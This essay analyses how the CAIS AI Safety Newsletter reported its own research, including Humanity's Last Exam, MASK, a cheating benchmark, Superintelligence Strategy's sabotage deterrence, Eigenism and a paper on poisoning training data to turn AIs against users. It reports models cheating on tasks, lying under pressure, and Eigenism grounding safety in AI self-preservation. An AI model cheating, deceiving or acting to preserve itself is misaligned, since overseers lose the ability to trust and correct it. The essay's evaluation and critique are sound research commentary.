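Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. CAIS and Scale AI asked experts to submit questions in September 2024 (on the 15th, according to a copy of CAIS's blog index on Longterm Wiki). The Express Tribune reported that the organizers wanted to find out when expert-level AI had arrived, and quoted Hendrycks as saying that OpenAI's new o1 model had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks". MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues created in 2020, was one of the older tests that models had outgrown. According to Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the exam, the idea came from a conversation in which Elon Musk told Hendrycks that tests like MMLU were too easy.

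The newsletter covered the first results from Humanity's Last Exam in issue #46, in January 2025. The heading, "CAIS and Scale AI Introduce Humanity's Last Exam", makes this the clearest attribution in any story on CAIS's technical work. But the story doesn't mention that Hendrycks had become an adviser to Scale AI two months earlier, or that he was behind MMLU, which it uses as its example of an outdated benchmark.

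According to the story, nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries contributed to a public set of more than 3,000 questions. Mathematics was the largest subject, with 1,102 questions, and about a tenth of the exam required the model to interpret an image. The best model, DeepSeek-R1 from China, got 9.4% right. Scale AI likewise reported that models answered fewer than 10% correctly, and called the exam "groundbreaking". The newsletter used similarly strong language, describing the exam's "unprecedented scope and difficulty".

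*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes testing each proposed question on leading AI models and rejecting it if the models answered correctly. The newsletter reported this step as proof of quality, but it is also part of why the first scores were low. A score of 9.4% is a good baseline for measuring progress, but a poor estimate of how much expert knowledge models had in early 2025.

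The same filter affects the finding on overconfidence. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The newsletter reported errors of 80% to over 90% and concluded that models "fail to recognize when questions exceed their capabilities". The models probably were overconfident, but even a well-calibrated model is sometimes confidently wrong, and an exam that selects for wrong answers will contain a disproportionate number of those cases.

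A third effect is that the filter lets through questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that gives the right answer appears to fail. The organizers therefore relied on human reviewers to catch mistakes. Reviewers with graduate-level training gave feedback on each question that passed the filter, and then organizers and expert reviewers decided whether to accept it. The newsletter called this "two rounds of expert peer review" and said the questions were "rigorously validated".

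That verdict was premature. After the release, Phan and colleagues held a public review so that outsiders could report problems with the questions. The exam now has 2,500 questions, at least 500 fewer than the newsletter announced. The paper also reports only that every model's calibration error was above 70%, a lower minimum than the newsletter gave.

The newsletter was more careful about what a high score would mean. It repeated the view in "Humanity's Last Exam" that a high score would show a model's expert-level knowledge on questions with definite answers, but not its ability to carry out tasks on its own. It also reported the paper's forecast that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

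The Center for AI Safety returned to the exam in July 2026, when issue #77 of its newsletter, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 45.5%, nearly five times DeepSeek-R1's result. One model's score doesn't settle whether the forecast came true, and OpenAI released the newer GPT-6 Astra in September. But the issue did update readers who had seen the first results, which the newsletter had not done when WMDP changed.

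### The cheating benchmark in issue #82

On 29 September 2026 the newsletter introduced another benchmark, this time for AI agents. In the introduction to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it as "a new benchmark that measures how often AI models cheat on various tasks". They don't name its maker there or in the subtitle, so readers who stop at the introduction can't tell whether it comes from CAIS or an outside group.

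The benchmark is probably CheatBench, which came out the same month. In issue #77, the Center for AI Safety had already reported a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had assessed. *CheatBench* (2026) measures cheating across ten categories, in work ranging from mathematical research to coding. The researchers give an agent a goal and some tools, plant opportunities to cheat, and record whether the agent takes them when the task becomes difficult. They found that cheating was common among current agents, but warned that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted.

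## Superintelligence Strategy and later papers of ideas

A paper about how governments will behave or what future AIs will value can't be checked by rerunning experiments, as CAIS's technical papers can, so its readers depend more on hearing the counterarguments. The most widely debated example is "Superintelligence Strategy", which Hendrycks published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. It sets out a national security strategy for superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

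### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) centers on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The paper argues that a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence has a strong motive to stop the project early, whatever the rival promises about peaceful use. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it could develop weapons that overcome even a nuclear deterrent. If the rival loses control, the AI itself could threaten every country.

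Superintelligence Strategy also describes sabotage as comparatively easy. Companies train leading models in enormous data centers that are hard to hide or bury, and the chips come from a fragile supply chain. A state could start with espionage, move on to covert tampering and cyberattacks, and physically strike the data centers if those failed. Governments that expect this response have less to gain from racing, so the threat alone may deter them.

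Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this balance to last on its own. They want states to agree on an escalation ladder (a shared understanding of which responses are more severe than others), accept inspections, and build data centers far from cities. They are especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one.

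The strategy's other two parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips much as they do nuclear material, and developers would guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the military. It includes making chips domestically in case China invades Taiwan, admitting more foreign AI scientists and giving AI agents clear legal duties.

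These parts have caused little argument. Mowshowitz called them conventional in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Wildeford and Delaney supported both in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, while rejecting much of the case for MAIM.

### How issue #49 presented the paper

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) led *AI Safety Newsletter #49* with *Superintelligence Strategy*. In the first sentence of the story, CAIS named all three authors with their positions and identified Hendrycks as its director. It then summarized each part of the strategy and recommended the longer expert version to people who work in policy. It did not mention that Hendrycks was also an adviser to Wang's company.

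The issue's other story is about MASK, a benchmark from CAIS and Scale AI that measures honesty separately from accuracy. Researchers ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to state a falsehood and compare the answers. CAIS reported that none of the 30 models stayed honest in more than half of cases. It also reported that representation engineering, the technique from its own 2023 paper, had only moderate success in making them more honest. Both stories give clear attribution, but the issue's introduction describes their subjects only as "two recent papers", so someone who read no further would not have known that both main stories were about the publisher's own work.

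In the strategy story, CAIS is less candid about limits than in the MASK story and includes no objections. It also changes the paper's main claim. CAIS wrote that the authors "propose a deterrence regime", but the paper's abstract says MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. The paper itself is inconsistent, because its introduction says MAIM "could emerge" and a later section calls it the default. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time opinion article by the same three authors, MAIM is a forecast: "we expect it will become the default regime".

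A proposal should be judged by whether it would make the world safer and governments could carry it out, while a description should be judged by whether it fits what governments are already doing. If MAIM is already in force, a race for sole control of superintelligence will provoke sabotage even if the United States rejects the idea. If MAIM is only a proposal, the United States could choose another policy. Wildeford and Delaney sketch one in which the United States protects its data centers and promises massive retaliation for any attack on them.

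They also complained that they could not tell which claim the paper was making. In the comments on their article, a defender of the paper conceded that this "could have been clearer". The newsletter's wording is more modest than the abstract's and easier to defend, but it omits the claim that readers could most easily have checked against events.

The comparison with nuclear weapons caused another problem. CAIS told readers that MAIM "mirrors" Mutual Assured Destruction, under which no state strikes first because it fears retaliation. Under MAIM, however, the sabotage is the first strike and comes before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks later drew this distinction himself in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which replied to several critics that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation.

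The newsletter also made the idea sound milder than it is by naming cyberattacks as the only kind of sabotage, although the paper's escalation ladder extends to physical strikes. Readers may therefore have wondered why CAIS recommended that data centers be far from cities.

### Whether rivals could see a project in time

Issue #49 seems to have gone out before the first detailed critiques appeared, so CAIS could not have reported them then. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, published one of the earliest, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, on 13 March 2025. They worried that nobody would know when a rival's project had become dangerous, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack by mistake. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

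Jason Ross Arnold developed the point that August in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argued that states can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its US competitors. Spies could also overestimate a rival's progress if they saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and concluded that it was close to superintelligence. Better spying would not fully solve the problem, because a spy who can monitor a project can probably also steal from it.

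Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but attributed the danger to the race itself. They argued that governments would fear a rival's superintelligence with or without MAIM, and that the inspections and talks MAIM recommends would give them better information. They also expected a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave governments time to react.

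This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the fear, but it is less convincing on mistaken attacks. A government that adopts sabotage as a policy will prepare plans and justifications in advance, making it easier to act on a false alarm. Inspections would help, but states have to agree to them first, and the most dangerous period may come before they do.

Critics also objected that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack, since AI improves gradually and no single step is as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion is a usable red line and that vague threats can deter too. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The example supports the point that vague threats can deter, but automating a little more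 research each month looks like ordinary business and is much harder to identify as hostile than bringing down a power grid.

### Whether sabotage would work or escalate

Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If the two losses are about equal, even a small chance of escaping sabotage makes racing worthwhile. David Abecassis similarly argued in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a determined racer would lose too little from an attack.

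Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a racer. The racer would have to spend money on protecting its data centers and would have a reason to avoid the riskiest methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. These benefits are real, but they only slow and steer a race, whereas the newsletter had told readers that the threat alone "could be sufficient to deter" it. A state could restore the deterrent by threatening to destroy more than the AI project. That would make racing worse for its rival than stopping, but it would also bring the two sides closer to war.

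Several critics thought war was already too likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND authors, wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related sites without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might accept the risk of American superintelligence rather than try to prevent it.

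Smaller attacks carry less risk but may achieve little. Mowshowitz doubted that sabotage could reliably delay a project by even a few months, and he wasn't sure how much such a delay would matter. He also expected human saboteurs to become less effective as AIs take over more of the work and the error checking. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger for the near future, because security at most AI companies is lax and fixing it would take time and money that anyone racing would rather spend on research.

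### Why no sabotage has followed

In a comment on issue #49, a reader objected, citing the journalist Robert Wright's point that, on current forecasts, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American AI projects. The reader asked why none seemed to be doing so.

One explanation, from Mowshowitz, is that governments seldom carry out preventive attacks even when the logic favors them. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Another, which Mazarr gave early in 2026, is that neither side seemed to be thinking the way MAIM predicts. American officials assumed they could keep their lead, and Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

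Hendrycks and Khoja had argued a few months earlier that attitudes would change as officials understood the stakes. They added that cyber forces routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Successful sabotage might also stay secret, and the trigger they care about most, a full recursion, had not yet occurred.

The lack of visible attacks therefore doesn't refute MAIM. The lack of restraint counts more heavily against the abstract's claim that MAIM "already describes" the situation. If the threat of sabotage had been working in 2025, governments and companies would have held back, but both countries were investing in AI at what Mazarr calls a "breakneck pace". The forecast in TIME is still open, but it may be properly tested soon, since Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that dramatically faster AI progress could be imminent.

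The dispute matters for how countries build data centers. Under MAIM, data centers should stay exposed enough for rivals to threaten. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and protect them, and to exchange promises with China not to attack each other's AI programs. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient.

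### The paper in later issues

The newsletter has kept promoting the paper but has done little to report this debate. Issues #49, #73 and #74 don't link to any of these critiques. In 2026 the closing list of CAIS work included "our paper on superintelligence strategy" and a separate link to AI Frontiers, the commentary site that published both Arnold's critique and the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. Readers could find the exchange there, but only if they knew to look for it.

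CAIS deserves credit for publishing a critic's reply on a site that it funds and Hendrycks edits, and for disclosing both facts below the reply. Khoja, who works at CAIS, recommended the reply as "perhaps" a better case for AI deterrence than the original paper. If he is right, the newsletter's closing list has been linking to the weaker version of the argument, which also answers none of these critics.

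The CAIS Action Fund has also promoted the paper, praising its recommendations as the "boldest, smartest" approach yet to national security in the age of AI. The Fund built its advice on the federal government's AI Action Plan around the paper's three parts, and it named all three authors both times. The newsletter has become less exact about who wrote the paper. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety wrote in *AISN #74* that "CAIS published the paper". This makes the connection with CAIS clear but omits Schmidt and Wang, so issue #49 is still the better guide to who wrote it.

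### Eigenism and AI betrayal

CAIS produced two more papers of ideas in the spring of 2026, and the newsletter gave each a full story. In May, *AISN #73* introduced "Eigenism", a theory of identity for humans and AIs in which an individual is a pattern of information. If an AI agent makes a thousand identical copies of itself and shuts down 999 of them when the task is done, this could look like 999 deaths on an ordinary view of identity. Under Eigenism, the pattern survives in the last copy, so the shutdown is more like closing browser tabs.

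The theory is also meant to give AIs a reason to care about people. A person and an AI that work together for years build memories that exist only in their relationship, so each becomes part of the other's pattern. The AI would then protect the person to preserve itself. CAIS concluded that such relationships may matter more for safety than imposing rules on AIs.

The story credits the paper to CAIS in its first sentence but includes no critics, though the paper is open to several objections. Even if shared memories are part of an AI's identity, the AI may not want to preserve them, because its goals depend on how developers train it. An AI loyal to its users might also harm strangers on their behalf. In 2023 the newsletter had warned that competition would favor AIs that preserve themselves, yet Eigenism makes self-preservation the basis of safety. That change may be defensible, but readers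 needed an explanation. CAIS instead wrote that the theory "shows why" AIs could have an intrinsic reason to care about humans.

The betrayal paper, in issue #74, is closer to the national security strategy. CAIS argued that adversaries will try to turn AIs against the organizations that use them. A country might make an enemy's autonomous weapons fire on friendly targets, or a programmer who lost a job to AI might take revenge on the company responsible. One cheap method is to post text or code online with hidden patterns that influence any model trained on it. Developers train on so much of the internet that they can't reliably filter out every poisoned sample. If they fear betrayal, they may hesitate to use AI for dangerous tasks or to let it build its own successors, an effect the paper calls "deterrence by betrayal".

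CAIS presented this paper as a complement to *Superintelligence Strategy*, and it does address one weakness of MAIM, since a state that can poison training data doesn't need to bomb hundreds of sites. But hidden sabotage deters only people who suspect it, so the most careful developers may slow down while reckless ones carry on. An AI with a planted loyalty is also dangerous, particularly if it controls weapons. The story mentions neither problem. Like the Eigenism story, it credits the paper to CAIS at once and names no critics.

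The story just before it, on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI, is much more critical. CAIS reported complaints that the Pope had not mentioned superintelligence or the threat to human existence, that he "dodges" hard questions about machines surpassing human intelligence, and that he seemed to dismiss AI personhood. It also covered objections to the Vatican's invitation to an Anthropic co-founder, and evidence that someone may have used AI to word or revise parts of the text.

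The contrast is partly natural, because an encyclical attracts public reactions within days and a new research paper may attract none. But CAIS could have asked an outside researcher for comment or raised the obvious questions itself, as it did in 2024 with another group's proposal for regulatory markets.
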